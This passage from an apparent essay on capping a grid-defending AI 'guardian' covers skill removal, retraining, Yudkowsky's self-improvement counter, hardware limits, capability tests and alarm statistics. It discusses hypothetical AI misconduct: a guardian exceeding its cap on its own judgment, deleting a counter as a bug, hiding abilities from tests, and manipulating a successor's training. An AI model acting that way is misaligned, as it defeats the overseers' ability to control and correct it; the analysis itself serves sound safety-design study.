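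The method is still some way from use in a guardian. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) explains that the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not how well it did real tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. It warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Repairing software and attacking it may well be entangled in this way.

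Roland and colleagues' method has to be in place from the start of training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, developed one for models that already exist. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The first step is to find the experts that handle hazardous text more often than ordinary text. For each expert $i$, the researchers calculate

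$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\rm harm} - f_i^{\rm std},$$

where $f_i^{\rm harm}$ and $f_i^{\rm std}$ are how often the router chooses that expert for hazardous and for ordinary text. They copy the experts with the largest differences. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the originals, while the router learns to keep the two apart. Finally they delete the copies and clean up some of the hazardous knowledge left in the originals.

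In Jin and colleagues' tests, further training restored a suppressed skill much more than a removed one. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. The best existing suppression method lowered the score to 44.1%, and removing the copied experts lowered it to 32.4%. After both versions received the same ordinary training on 250 million tokens, the suppressed version recovered to 78.3%, but the version without the experts reached only 42.8%.

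A guardian whose cap depended on suppression could therefore lose most of the cap during routine maintenance, without anyone trying to lift it. Removal held up much better, though the score still rose by about ten points. Neither experiment covers a guardian that keeps notes. If it writes down what it learned while a module was attached, the notes will remain after the module is removed.

### Retraining and replacement

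Further training changes the guardian's parameters, so it can add skills that no dormant module contains. Engineers might train it on records of the new attack until it recognizes each variant. The same training can weaken its safeguards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that someone could almost certainly use further training to deliberately remove a model's learned safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training can also weaken them by accident.

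A successor offers the most additional reach. In AISI's simulated company network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks used for this comparison, and on several of them the gains were greatest on harder tasks. If an attack is truly beyond the guardian's reach, a successor may be the only kind of growth that helps. The grid operators couldn't train one in three days, so they would need one in reserve.

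The old guardian might also influence the new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as a risk within AI companies, where a widely used model could manipulate how engineers train its successors and the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe. In an emergency, the existing guardian would probably be the fastest assistant available for training the new one and checking its safety.

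Operators may do better to start several kinds of growth at once and put into use only the mildest one that lets the guardian handle the threat. Trying one kind at a time, starting with the smallest change and stopping when the guardian is able enough, seems sensible, but each attempt takes time. With three days' warning, operators could lose one finding out that extra computation doesn't help.

### Yudkowsky's improvements counter

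The oldest detailed proposal for enforcing a cap on growth is the "controlled ascent" for a self-improving AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky summed up the idea as "Slow down and ask for directions." His example is a primitive program that makes about 1,000 improvements to itself on an ordinary day, such as new rules of thumb, better settings or discoveries.

In the simplest version, a counter shuts the program down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. The program checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal between hourly checks. Yudkowsky then refined this by counting only improvements that no programmer has reviewed. When the programmers confirm that the system still looks sound, the count of unreviewed improvements falls. What happens next depends on how high it climbs:

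- At 10,000, the program sends the programmers an early alert.
- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself but keeps running.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

The gap between the last two leaves room for automatic learning that continues after deliberate improvement stops. If the programmers took two weeks off during an ordinary period, they would return to about 14,000 unreviewed improvements, which is enough to trigger an alert but far too few to trigger a stop.

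A guardian improving itself in an emergency would reach these limits much sooner. Yudkowsky also considers a program making 10,000 improvements an hour while its programmers watch and keep approving them. At that rate, the alert comes after one hour, the stop after five, and the shutdown six minutes later if the improvements continue. Engineers upgrading the grid guardian would have to review up to 50,000 changes every five hours for three days. They could press the approval button that often but could hardly examine the changes, and the counter registers only whether they pressed the button.

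Yudkowsky acknowledged other gaps in the counter. It counts a trivial adjustment the same as a major discovery, so it misses rapid growth in the quality of improvements. It also fails if the program becomes generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought the counter would provide 90% of the possible function for 10% of the effort, and recommended it for any self-improving system.

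He also argued that an AI mature enough to notice the counter might delete it as an apparent bug, or realize that someone had switched off its self-improvement and see that as a problem to fix. He concluded that beyond a certain level of ability, a safeguard works only if the AI's own goals give it a reason to cooperate.

His proposed reason is that the AI could be wrong about itself. It values self-improvement because it expects to serve its purpose better afterwards. If it grows too far without outside guidance, that expectation becomes doubtful, and further growth may damage its goals. In his example, a step of long-term growth is normally worth +1,000, but −100 once the count passes 50,000 and −10,000 once it passes 51,000. The AI keeps its earlier improvements but has reason to wait before adding more. An AI that understands this might even report improvements the counter missed.

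If a guardian accepts the cap because unsupervised growth would probably do more harm than good, it should reconsider when an attack makes staying weak more harmful. With Yudkowsky's numbers, any benefit above 100 would outweigh the penalty for one step past the first limit. In an emergency, the guardian would then exceed the cap on its own judgment, before anyone authorized it. To prevent this, the guardian would also have to accept the cap because its judgment about when to grow is fallible.

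Yudkowsky also intended the pause to be temporary. He doubted that any sound system of goals could justify a permanent delay, or a series of delays that the AI came to see as a loss of nerve. Keeping a guardian capped for decades is close to such a delay. The best reply is probably that the reason for the cap lasts as long as people cannot check a stronger system's goals, and a guardian that understood this would not see the delay as a loss of nerve.

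### Limits built into hardware

Operators who don't want to depend on the guardian's cooperation could build the limit into its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that would let AI developers prove what they are or are not doing with their chips. Its main parts are a processor that monitors the AI chip's use for compliance with a set of rules and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering.

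The idea suits a guardian because the rules can change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the system should accept an update only if enough parties, named in advance, approve it. Different changes could need different approvals. For the grid guardian, the default rule might allow a fixed amount of computation per day, and the chips would allow more only after, say, three of five named institutions had signed the change. If someone tried to break in and bypass the rule, the enclosure could permanently disable the chip.

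The tamper response is also a weakness, because an attacker who could set it off would destroy the guardian's hardware. Petrie and Aarne therefore list keeping false positives rare among their design goals.

The system is a proposal, and its strongest version would take years to spread. Adding it to all leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years, and older chips would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An operator could equip one guardian's data center sooner, and retrofitted devices or changes to the chips' built-in software would be faster still. But until ordinary chips become obsolete, a copy of the guardian could run on them without the cap.

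A hardware limit also controls only what the hardware can detect. The hardware can count calculations and perhaps recognize a training run, so it is well suited to enforcing limits on computing time, copies and retraining. It would not by itself have detected the change of harness in ARC Prize's test, which raised the model's score and reduced its token use.

### Safety margins in training

AI companies have tried to stop short of dangerous abilities by testing models as they grow. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in a model's "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning with a sixfold safety buffer before the dangerous level.

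The two numbers fit together. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of $T$, so that the warning comes at $T/6$. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below the warning level and then grows fourfold before the next. It reaches

$$4 \times \frac{T}{6} \approx 0.67\,T,$$

which is still below the danger level. If a model overshot anyway, staff were to lock down access to it at once, and the company's leaders would decide whether to delete it.

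This arithmetic covers growth through training, but a guardian can also use up the buffer by using more computation when it runs. At MIRI's exchange rate, a sixfold increase in training has about the same effect as a twelvefold increase in running computation, because $6^{1.4} \approx 12$. AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens was larger, at twentyfold. The comparison is rough because the exchange rate is an average that varies between tasks, but it suggests that a guardian could use up the whole buffer in an afternoon without any training. Anthropic's policy partly allowed for such changes by also requiring tests every three months, but that schedule is far too slow for an emergency.

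According to the changelog in Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the right size. It kept the fourfold interval at the time but lengthened the three-month interval to six months after finding that frequent deadlines left teams less time for thorough tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. One of its reasons, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), was that crossing a threshold could lead to expensive protections or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A guardian's operators would have the same incentive, especially during an attack, when declaring that the guardian had outgrown its limits might mean switching off their only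 defense.

### What a capability test can miss

All these methods depend on knowing what the guardian can do, and tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on a model's abilities. A model may fail a test because it ran out of tokens, the testers used poor software, or its safety training made it refuse. A misaligned model may also hide an ability if it recognizes the test.

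The clearest example is AISI's standard hacking tests, which stop each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that without this limit, the latest models fail too few of the test tasks for their time horizons to be calculated. The limit keeps results comparable between models, but it understates what each model can do. It also understates progress, because newer models gain more from extra computation. Across the past year's releases, measured time horizons grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

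A test result describes an AI system in one configuration, and the guardian's emergency configuration will be a different one. This problem is usually less severe in ordinary engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design an aircraft or a nuclear plant to a specification and then check that it conforms. AI developers, however, discover a system's abilities after training, and those abilities can change with new training, new surrounding software or a new setting.

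Self-improvement has been especially hard to define. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, noting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was how to judge progress that stayed steady but would have slowed without AI's help. A guardian's operators would face similar questions if their cap forbade "significant" self-improvement.

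A cap on measured ability is hard to enforce. Operators can enforce a cap on tokens, copies, permissions and training runs, but these are a poor guide to ability. They would do best to limit what they can count and then test the guardian well above those limits, perhaps with twenty times its daily token budget and better software than it normally has. Such tests would still give only a lower bound on its ability, but a more useful one than tests within the limits.

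Underestimating the guardian also causes unnecessary upgrades. If operators believe it can handle only two-hour problems, when it could handle fourteen-hour ones with a larger token budget, they may conclude that an attack is beyond it and start retraining when raising the budget would have been enough. In the three-policy model, this is a false alarm and carries the full 10% risk of misalignment.

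## Detecting a threat that exceeds the guardian's ability

An outward tripwire should go off when a threat is stronger than the guardian, so its designers need to estimate the strength of both. An attack is a reason for growth only if the guardian can't defeat it, regardless of how severe the attack is. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what the guardian can do, so operators are uncertain about the guardian's strength as well as the attacker's.

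### Comparing the threat with the guardian

Suppose the operators measure both sides in hours of skilled work, as AISI does for hacking tasks. Tests suggest that the guardian can handle 14-hour tasks, and analysts estimate that stopping a new attack is a 7-hour task. The guardian seems to have twice the ability it needs, but either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Let $T$ be the estimated difficulty of the threat and $A$ the guardian's estimated ability, with typical errors of $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_A$ doublings. The chance that the threat exceeds the guardian is then

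$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_2 T - \log_2 A}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With errors of one doubling each, $p$ is 24%.

Whether 24% justifies an upgrade depends on how dangerous the upgrade is. In the three-policy model, with an 80% chance that growth arrives in time and a 10% chance that a rushed upgrade is misaligned, upgrading leaves a 28% chance of failure if the threat really exceeds the guardian and creates a 10% chance if it doesn't. Doing nothing fails with probability $p$. Upgrading is therefore safer when

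$$p > 0.28p + 0.1(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 12%. On these numbers the tripwire should go off once the estimated difficulty passes 4.5 hours, less than a third of the guardian's estimated ability. Better tests would allow a smaller margin. If the operators halved their error about the guardian, they could wait until 5.7 hours.

But this calculation assumes that a misaligned guardian is no worse than a blackout. If it is five times as bad, $p$ has to exceed 56%, and the tripwire shouldn't trigger until the estimated difficulty reaches about 16 hours, which is more than the guardian seems able to handle. If it is ten times as bad, no value of $p$ makes the upgrade worthwhile. The safety margin can therefore put the tripwire above or below the guardian's ability, and operators can't set it until they have decided how bad a misaligned guardian would be.

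Operators could avoid some of the guesswork by recording each day whether the guardian closed every intrusion before the attackers changed their method. Repeated failures over several days would suggest that the threat now exceeds the guardian's ability, whatever the absolute strength of either side. The record wouldn't show why the guardian failed, so the operators would still need to check whether it merely lacked computing time. The method also assumes that the guardian detects the attacks that beat it.

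### How long detection takes

Bad days also happen by chance, and the statistical theory of *quickest change detection* concerns how soon an observer can tell a real change from bad luck. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence that something has changed:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

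Here $x_n$ is the latest observation, $p_0(x_n)$ is its probability in ordinary conditions, and $p_1(x_n)$ is its probability after the change. The score rises when the observation is more probable after the change than in ordinary conditions, and falls when it is less probable. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a set threshold. Because the score never falls below zero, years of quiet can't lower it so far that a new attack takes longer to detect.

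For the grid guardian, suppose that 20% of days are bad in ordinary conditions and 40% are bad once a threat exceeds its ability. A bad day then adds $\ln(0.4/0.2)$, or 0.69, to the score, and a good day subtracts 0.29. In ordinary conditions the score drifts down and stays near zero. After the change it rises by about 0.1 a day on average. This average is the information per observation, $I$, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

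Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how well such a rule can perform. He measured false alarms by $\gamma$, the average number of observations before one occurs in ordinary conditions, and, as the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, he judged each rule by its worst-case average delay. With the threshold at $\ln\gamma$, the score needs about $\ln\gamma / I$ observations to climb from zero, so

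$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

Lorden showed that as $\gamma$ grows, no rule with the same rate of false alarms can improve on this to first order. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) describes George Moustakides's later proof that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. The formula is therefore close to a limit on how well any guardian's tripwire can perform with a given stream of evidence.

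With one observation a day, a century between false alarms means that $\gamma$ is 36,500 and $\ln\gamma$ is about 10.5.

| Average time between false alarms | Information per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 0.1 | 105 days |
| One year | 0.1 | 59 days |
| One century | 1 | 10.5 days |
| One year | 1 | 6 days |

Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms cuts the delay by less than half, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the number of false alarms. Ten times better evidence cuts the delay by 90%. Spending money on sensors will therefore usually help far more than making the threshold more sensitive.

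Operators with a fixed deadline may prefer to start from the delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, considers this reverse problem, in which a designer sets the permissible delay and tries to minimize false alarms. Rearranging Lorden's formula gives $\gamma \approx e^{I \times \text{delay}}$. If $I$ is 0.1 and the operators need an alarm within 60 days, they can expect a false one about every 13 months. If they need it within 30 days, they can expect one about every 20 days. The formula is only rough at intervals that short, but an alarm that goes off falsely every few weeks is useless as a reason to upgrade.

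The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the designers know what the data will look like after the change. A guardian's operators can collect years of data from ordinary days, but nobody has seen the attack that will exceed its ability. If the designers build the score for 40% bad days and the real attack produces 22%, the score drifts downward on average and reaches its threshold only by chance.

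### How many alarms are real

Even a good tripwire will produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. The assumed rate in the three-policy model was 0.5 threats per century. A tripwire that catches nine in ten of them produces 0.45 real alarms per century. If it also produces one false alarm per century, 31% of its alarms are real. If it produces one false alarm a year, only about one alarm in 220 is real.

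A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. A daily test that raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in a thousand will produce about 36 of them over a century, and only 1.2% of its alarms will be real.

For comparison, a 12% chance justified an upgrade. A tripwire reaches that only if it has no more than about three false alarms per century. If a misaligned guardian is five times as bad as a blackout, the required chance is 56%, which limits the tripwire to one false alarm in about 280 years. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so with $I$ at 0.1, going from one false alarm in 100 years to one in 280 lengthens it from 105 days to 115. A strict threshold is therefore worth the added delay if the warning time is long enough.

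But nobody could check such a rate by experience. An operator who has run the tripwire for ten years without a false alarm has little idea whether the true rate is one in 30 years or one in 300. Records from tripwires already in use are valuable because they include faults that designers left out of their formulas.

### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

Planetary defense uses public numerical thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an asteroid larger than 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a mission if the asteroid is also larger than 50 meters and the impact would come within 50 years. After its first warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4, IAWN agreed to issue another if the chance of impact rose above 10%, the threshold for planning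 on the ground, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025).

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), written for NASA, recounts how a telescope in Chile found the asteroid two days after its closest approach to Earth. The asteroid was about 60 meters across, large enough to devastate a city, and might have hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Estimated chance of impact | What people did |
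|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Observatories made routine follow-up observations |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN issued its first formal warning outside an exercise |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Larger telescopes kept observing |
| 20 February | Below 1% | Analysts judged another rise unlikely |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

The rise was an ordinary effect of better measurement. Early on, the asteroid's possible paths in 2032 covered a large region that included Earth. Suppose, for simplicity, that they were spread evenly along a strip a million kilometers long. Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometers wide, would fill 1.3% of it. If new observations shrink the strip to 410,000 kilometers and Earth is still inside, the chance of impact rises to 3.1%. If the strip shrinks again and no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to almost nothing. Detlef Koschny, who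 chairs the mission-planning group, gave the same explanation to Scientific American while the estimate was still rising. The chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon followed a similar course. It reached 4.3% in June 2025, and IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that it dropped to zero in March 2026.

A guardian's operators should expect this pattern too. A sound estimate already reflects where it may go next, even though a rise makes people want to act before it goes higher. Of 100 asteroids that each have a 1% chance of impact, about one will hit. No more than ten can ever reach a 10% chance, because otherwise more than one would hit. If the estimates are sound, each higher threshold therefore filters out most of the remaining false alarms.

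A 1% threshold was tolerable because the response was mild. The warning led to more observations and some notifications. The mission-planning group's criteria for starting work had been met, but the group decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in the spring, since it would lose little time. By contrast, an upgrade at 1% would carry a 10% risk of misalignment to meet a threat that is absent 99 times in 100.

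Radar could have ended the episode much sooner, because it measures an asteroid's position extremely well. The one suitable radar could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, and by then its operators had not heard that the object was unusual. The radar specialist Lance Benner thought the larger Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have shown early on that the asteroid was not a threat. NASA is now experimenting with automatic alerts for objects at a lower level of concern. Such objects appear two or three times a year, and the number will grow, because two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones.

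The asteroid tripwire measures only the threat, not the ability to respond to it. When engineers assessed that ability for 2024 YR4, they found that a spacecraft would in theory have to leave in December 2025 to reach the asteroid well before its next pass by Earth in 2028. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that nobody could prepare such a mission that quickly with current technology. Astronomers had eight years' notice of a possible impact, but the best opportunity to study or deflect the asteroid would have come too soon.

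### False alarms of nuclear attack

Systems that warn of nuclear attack have to work much faster, and they might set off a response that is among the worst imaginable. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how the American system raises an alarm in stages. The counts below, for 1977 to 1983, come from that paper and from Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

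| Stage | What leads to it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One sensor system suggests a possible attack | 43 to 255 a year |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second sensor system seems to confirm it | None or two a year |
| Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president | Officers have high confidence in the attack | None known |

Over the seven years, there were about 1,000 display conferences and six threat assessments, so officers dismissed more than 99% of alarms at the lowest stage. Barrett and colleagues' model covers both the United States and Russia, and its base case gives a median estimate of about one false alarm per century at the highest stage. The guardian's worked example uses the same rate, which took two continental networks of satellites and radars to achieve.

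On 9 November 1979, software that simulated an attack got into the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a military assistant woke the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

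The same false attack had appeared on screens at three command centers, but their agreement did not confirm it, because one computer had supplied all three. The radars provided an independent check because they observed the sky directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the radar sites told the warning center they saw no attack. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) observes that the most important work of America's warning satellites had been to show that nobody had launched missiles.

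On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment, but the visual picture didn't confirm the launches, and he reported the alarm as false. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war.

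Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, praises Petrov's judgment but thinks the danger "somewhat exaggerated". At least three higher command centers would have assessed the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but was not one. The Soviet leadership planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. It could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive.

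That is also a reason to be careful with Barrett and colleagues' model, which assumes that the Soviet and American systems worked similarly and that leaders on both sides might launch before an attack landed. A guardian's operators can copy only part of the Soviet arrangement. They could reserve chips and gather the people who must approve an upgrade while they wait for confirmation, but they can't wait for the blackout if that is the harm they want to prevent.

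Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, doubted that one would consist of only a few missiles, and knew that the new satellite system was unreliable. But the same reasoning could have led an officer to dismiss a real attack. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him. A tripwire with many false alarms may cause unneeded upgrades and lead its operators to ignore it.

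### Independent sensors and staged alarms

Information from independent sources adds together in Lorden's formula. If a second sensor supplies another 0.1 of information a day, $I$ becomes 0.2, and the delay at one false alarm per century falls from 105 days to 53. A second display of the first sensor's data adds no information. Reports from customers who have lost power would probably count as independent of the guardian's own security logs, but a second copy of the guardian reading the same logs would not.

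A staged alarm uses independence differently, by having a separate sensor check each alarm from the first stage. Suppose the first stage has one false alarm a year, and the second sensor confirms 90% of real threats but only 1% of false alarms. Over a century, an average of 0.4 real alarms and one false alarm pass both stages, so 29% of the final alarms are real. If a shared fault makes the second sensor confirm 10% of false alarms, ten false alarms pass and only 4% of the final alarms are real. On the model's numbers, a 29% chance that the threat is real might justify an upgrade, but a 4% chance clearly does not.

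Shared faults often come from the operators. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command center. The American mistake of 1979 was similar. Operators will also want to rehearse emergencies with their guardian, so they need to make sure that an exercise can't trigger the tripwire as if it were a real threat.

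Three centers calculated the asteroid's chance of impact by different methods, and IAWN issued its warning only after all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%. Their agreement protected against an error in calculation, but they all relied on the same telescope observations, so the analysts also had to discard measurements that used outdated star catalogs and compare telescopes to find biases.

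Confirmation takes time, and there may not be enough of it. In Barrett and colleagues' model, American leaders would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide about a land-based missile if one type of sensor were enough, and 15 if they needed both satellites and radar. The model also treats the time needed to resolve an alarm as random, so that with an average of $y$ minutes, the chance that it remains unresolved after $w$ minutes is

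$$e^{-w/y}.$$

If $y$ is 3.5 minutes, an alarm has a 0.3% chance of outlasting a 20-minute deadline. For a missile from a nearby submarine, which leaves about three minutes, the chance is about 40%. The chance is higher because the officers have less time to find the mistake, not because the sensors are worse.

Crises weaken the safeguards further. During one, American officers would have accepted a single sensor as sufficient evidence and counted even an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. This is partly reasonable, since an attack is more likely in a crisis and an attacker would want to blind the sensors. But ordinary breakdowns still happen in crises. In the model, crises take up less than 0.2% of the time on average but produce about half of the risk of accidental nuclear war. A guardian's operators would also be tempted to drop the requirement for a second confirmation when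 tension was highest, so they should probably decide beforehand how far they will relax it.

### Threats that are stronger than they look

A larger asteroid is harder to deflect but easier to see, because it reflects more sunlight. Many threats to a guardian don't become easier to detect as they become more dangerous. An attacker skilled enough to defeat the guardian's repairs may also be able to hide, so the most dangerous attacks could leave the least evidence.

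Detection takes much longer when a threat changes the data less. In the grid example, a threat that raised the share of bad days from 20% to 40% took about 105 days to detect. If the share rises only to 30%, the information per day falls to 0.028 and detection takes about a year. If it rises to 22%, detection takes more than 23 years, even with a score designed for exactly that change. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies an extreme form of the problem, in which the data after the change become more similar to ordinary data as the observer demands fewer false alarms.

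Lorden's formula also suggests how much evidence an attacker can leave before the alarm goes off. On average, that happens once the total reaches $\ln\gamma$, or about 10.5 for one false alarm per century. An attack that needs 30 days to succeed can leave about 0.35 a day, while one that needs three days can leave about 3.5 a day and needs little concealment. The danger depends on how much harm the attacker can do before the total reaches 10.5, and a more capable attacker can usually do more.

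The hardest case is a concealed AI that is more capable than the guardian. Goertzel compares the guardian to a supervisor of chimps, but here the guardian would be one of the chimps. It might notice the rival AI and still misjudge it, because the rival's plans may depend on methods that the guardian doesn't understand.

Operators could look for resources that a clever AI can't easily do without, such as chips and electricity. A new data center is hard to hide, and it stays the same size however clever the system inside becomes. However, physical resources are a poor guide to ability, as ARC Prize's test of two harnesses showed. Watching data centers would probably reveal a large project under construction, but might miss a small, efficient one or a system that had taken over other people's computers.

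The guardian's own unexplained failures are another possible sign. If repairs that used to work stop working, the operators have evidence of a stronger opponent even if nobody can identify it. This sign helps only if the opponent does its harm in steps and the grid can survive the early ones. An opponent that stays hidden and then acts once, irreversibly, leaves no such record. Against that kind of threat, growth would probably have almost no chance of arriving in time, which makes growth on demand worse than even a fixed cap in the three-policy model. The operators would do better to raise the guardian's everyday ability, or to disconnect whatever the opponent could use to do irreversible harm.

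## Who authorizes an upgrade during an emergency

After the tripwire goes off, someone has to decide whether the guardian may grow, and the decision uses up warning time. If the grid operators take one of their three days to decide, the engineers have two left, and the upgrade is less likely to be ready in time. If they decide in five minutes, they will probably approve more upgrades in response to false alarms. Whoever holds the authority could also use it for purposes unrelated to protecting the grid.

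### Who could decide

| Who decides | Time needed | Unnecessary upgrades | Necessary upgrades that come late or never | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (growth is automatic) | Seconds | One for every false alarm | None, if the tripwire works | Anyone who can set off the tripwire |
| One official | Minutes to hours | Some | Some, especially if the official is out of reach | The official, or anyone who deceives or threatens them |
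| A quorum of several parties | Hours to a day | Few, if members judge separately | Few, if enough members are available | A group large enough to approve or to block |
| A legislature | Days to weeks | Few, except in a panic | Many | The majority, or a party that gains from delay |
| An international body | Days to months | Few | Most | Any state with a veto |
| The operators at first, then others who must confirm | Minutes to start | One for every plausible alarm, but brief | Few at first | Whoever can start the upgrade or prevent it from lapsing |

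The times are rough estimates. The errors are easier to calculate, at least for a quorum. Suppose that each of $n$ members approves a justified upgrade with probability $p$, that they judge independently, and that $k$ approvals are enough. The chance of approval is then

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The same formula gives the rate of mistaken approvals if $p$ is the chance that a member approves an unjustified upgrade. The comparison of the rules below assumes that each member has an 80% chance of approving a justified upgrade and a 20% chance of approving an unjustified one, and that 31% of alarms are real, as given earlier.

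| Rule | Justified upgrades approved | Unjustified upgrades approved | Share of approved upgrades that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| One official | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% | 88% |
| Five of five | 33% | 0.03% | 99.8% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials leads to fewer unnecessary upgrades and fewer missed necessary ones than leaving the decision to one official. Requiring all five to approve prevents nearly all unnecessary upgrades but also blocks two thirds of the necessary ones. Every official needs a deputy, because if each has only a 70% chance of answering the phone in time, 61% of necessary upgrades get three approvals instead of 94%.

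In the three-policy model, automatic growth gives a 21% chance of failure over a century. Putting one official in charge leaves that figure almost unchanged, because the harm from wrongly refusing necessary upgrades roughly cancels the benefit of stopping false alarms. A three-of-five quorum lowers it to about 15% if its members decide instantly. If deliberation reduces the chance of growth arriving in time from 80% to about 63%, the quorum is no safer than automatic growth.

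Legislatures can act faster than their reputation suggests. On 14 September 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the US Congress authorized the president to use military force, by 98–0 in the Senate and 420–1 in the House of Representatives. Three days would just meet the grid operators' deadline, but such votes don't provide much of a check. Everyone in Congress had also seen the attacks, whereas few legislators could judge a report that an unfamiliar program was outpacing the guardian's repairs.

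An international body can also act quickly if no member blocks it. The United Nations Security Council condemned North Korea's invasion of the South on 25 June 1950, the day it began. It could do so because the Soviet Union, which had a veto, was boycotting the meetings. If a country with a veto launched the attack on the grid, the guardian would probably stay at its cap.

Provisional growth avoids much of the delay. The operators start the upgrade on their own authority, and it lapses after, say, 24 hours unless a quorum confirms it. This works well for extra computing time or a temporary permission, which operators can withdraw, but badly for retraining, because a misaligned guardian might do harm in the first hour or interfere with the vote. The operators could therefore raise the token budget automatically, let one official grant new permissions, and require a quorum for any change to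 the model's parameters.

### Majorities that rise with each renewal

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a provisional power for governments in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He designed it for the aftermath of a major terrorist attack, when a government fears a second one and wants to detain suspects on less evidence than usual. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

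In a legislature of 100 members, 50 would have to withhold their votes to block the first extension, but only 21 would have to do so to block the fourth. The rule makes it harder for emergency powers to outlast the emergency, because supporters have to persuade more people each time as the original shock fades.

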